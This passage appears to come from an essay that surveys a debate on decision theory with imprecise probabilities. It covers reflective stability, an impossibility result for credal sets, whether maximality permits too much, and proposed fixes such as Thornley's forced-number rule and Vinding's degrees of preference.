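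The hyperplane's normal vector now assigns a utility to each outcome instead of a probability to each state. The agent always chooses a lottery with the highest expected utility. If several lotteries tie, a second list of utilities breaks the tie, then a third, and so on until only one lottery is left. Conversely, every agent that chooses this way is reflectively stable, because a successor who does best in each scenario also does best on average.

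The theorem takes the probabilities of the outcomes as given, which limits its force against imprecise beliefs. It applies to a choice between a 50% and a 60% chance of a prize, but not to a bet on X when p(X) could be anything from 0.4 to 0.6, because no single lottery describes that bet. A person with a credal set can accept the whole theorem for coins and dice and still have no exact probability for X.

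The first axiom also excludes people who care about their actions as well as the results. A commenter on the essay gave the example of a dancer who enjoys moving for its own sake. The author conceded that counting the movement as part of the outcome breaks the theorem, which requires that any action could lead to any outcome. The author also admits that people seldom appoint their own successors, but hopes that adopting a plan is like appointing a future self to carry it out. The essay lists several ways in which real thinking doesn't fit this model.

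### Applying stability to sets of probabilities

*A simple impossibility result* tries to extend the April theorem to agents with sets of probability functions. It starts from the view that a utility is whatever combines with probabilities, through expected utility maximization, to produce actions. On this view, someone who gives up precise probabilities can't assume they still have utilities. If this is right, maximality as usually defined makes no sense, because it compares expected utilities under each function in the credal set.

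A defender of maximality can answer that known chances are enough to give utilities a meaning. A person might be unsure how likely X is but still be able to say what chance of a great prize they would exchange for a modest prize. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem needs only choices of that kind. The answer is less convincing if the person can't describe the outcomes they care about, which DiGiovanni thinks is our situation when we try to improve the whole future.

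The essay then derives a contradiction from three principles: the agent's choice must depend only on the set of probability functions over outcomes, swapping the consequences of two actions must swap the agent's probabilities of taking them, and the agent must be reflectively stable.

Suppose the agent's set contains two probability functions. On the first, action A makes an event happen and action B prevents it. On the second, A prevents the event and B makes it happen. The event's probabilities on the two functions are then (1,0) if the agent takes A and (0,1) if the agent takes B. Swapping the consequences of A and B gives the same set of functions, so by the first two principles the agent must take each action with probability 0.5. This gives the event a probability of 0.5 on both functions, or (0.5,0.5).

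Before acting, the agent can hand the decision to someone who will take A with probability 0.75, which would give (0.75, 0.25). Reflective stability requires the agent to keep the decision, and so to choose (0.5, 0.5) over (0.75, 0.25).

Now suppose a fair coin determines whether the decision arises at all. If it doesn't, the event's probability is (1,0) whatever anyone does. If the agent keeps the decision, the result is the average of (0.5,0.5) and (1,0), which is (0.75,0.25). If the agent hands it to someone who would always take B, the result is the average of (0,1) and (1,0), which is (0.5,0.5). Reflective stability again requires the agent to keep the decision, which now means choosing (0.75,0.25) over (0.5,0.5), the opposite of the choice it required from the same menu before.

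If the agent wants the event to happen, maximin recommends (0.5,0.5) each time, and we have already seen that maximin can recommend different things before and after a person learns which choice they face. An agent who always used the first function would avoid this contradiction. They would take A in the original decision and never want to hand it to anyone else.

That agent breaks the second principle, because the choice depends on which function they have adopted, and nothing in the set favors that function over the others. A defender of imprecision could therefore reject the second principle and adopt a function to keep choices stable. This would be a convention, like driving on the left, and wouldn't require the agent to think the adopted function more accurate than the others. The essay doesn't insist on precise beliefs. It suggests that the definition of stability may need to change,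 or that generalizations of probability should come from the theory of knowledge rather than from principles of rational action. It also considers whether there may be no right way to act on imprecise beliefs.

### Almost back to where we began

Even without these principles, a person with a credal set may do much the same calculations as a precise maximizer. Thornley's rule lets them choose the option that is best on the probabilities they would name if forced to give numbers. If several options tie, Thornley suggests in *Challenging the unawareness argument with third actions and mixed actions* changing a probability slightly, say from 80% to 79.999%, until one option is best.

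A commenter objected that the behaviour may be similar but the idea behind it is very different. A precise maximizer chooses an option because their beliefs make it best, while an imprecise person chooses it because they must do something and want to avoid impermissible options. Thornley conceded in reply that "almost" might be an overstatement.

When several options are permissible, Thornley still prefers to choose between them by the forced number, for a reason that doesn't come from any of the theorems. We are uncertain which moral theory is right, so it makes sense to give some weight to the view that the forced number is what matters. This is a reason to act on a precise probability without believing it. But Clifton's objection to "thin" support applies here too, since common-sense morality might strongly favour an option that ranks second by the forced number.

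### Does maximality permit too much?

In comments on *What are your cruxes for imprecise probabilities*, Kaarel also complained that if we use maximality to avoid committing to probabilities, "basically everything becomes permissible". Suppose a policy will do either one unit of good or one unit of harm, and the probability of good is between 0.45 and 0.65. The policy's expected value runs from −0.1 to 0.3, so maximality permits supporting it, opposing it or doing nothing. If the lower limit were 0.51 instead, maximality would require supporting it.

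An essay by Magnus Vinding that shared second prize in the 2026 competition objects to such abrupt changes and proposes degrees of preference instead. According to the judges' comments that Aldred and Tremlett published, one of its formulas takes the difference between the midpoints of two options' expected-value ranges and divides it by the sum of their half-widths. Here the policy's midpoint is 0.1 and its half-width is 0.2, while doing nothing is worth exactly 0, so the policy is preferable to degree 0.5. One judge doubted that this would help in practice, because the limits of a credal set may be too vague for us to tell even which midpoint is higher.

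DiGiovanni agrees that it is strange and disturbing if nearly everything is permissible, but blames the value system rather than the imprecise beliefs. An impartial altruist has to weigh every effect of an action on everyone, however far in the future. We have little reason to expect clear answers from such a value system, so it would be a mistake to choose our beliefs in order to get them. This is a fair reply about the distant future, but it doesn't help with ordinary decisions. If a rule permitted nearly everything in an ordinary decision, the person's credal set would probably be too wide.

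Maximality also permits less when a person considers whole policies. Suppose a friend will give $1,000 to a cause by default, $2,000 if we recommend it, and nothing if we advise against it. We don't know whether $1,000 does good or harm on balance, so its expected value v may be positive or negative. We are about to learn something that will raise or lower v by a small amount e, with equal probability.

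If we say nothing, the expected value is v. If we recommend the cause after good news and advise against it after bad news, the expected value is ½ × 2(v + e) + ½ × 0 = v + e. The second policy is better by e on every probability function in the credal set, so maximality forbids staying silent, even though we still don't know whether the cause does good. But this assumes that the news has an exactly known chance of being good and that we will receive it anyway. DiGiovanni pointed out that looking for the news would have side effects, and that the friend's extra money might have effects that our small discovery gives no evidence about.

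If maximality permits everything, then it permits acting on a precise best guess, and some people conclude that they may as well keep doing so. DiGiovanni answers that they may, but that they can no longer justify this by its total consequences. Their choice might then depend on other values, such as honesty or compassion for people nearby, which could lead to a quite different action.
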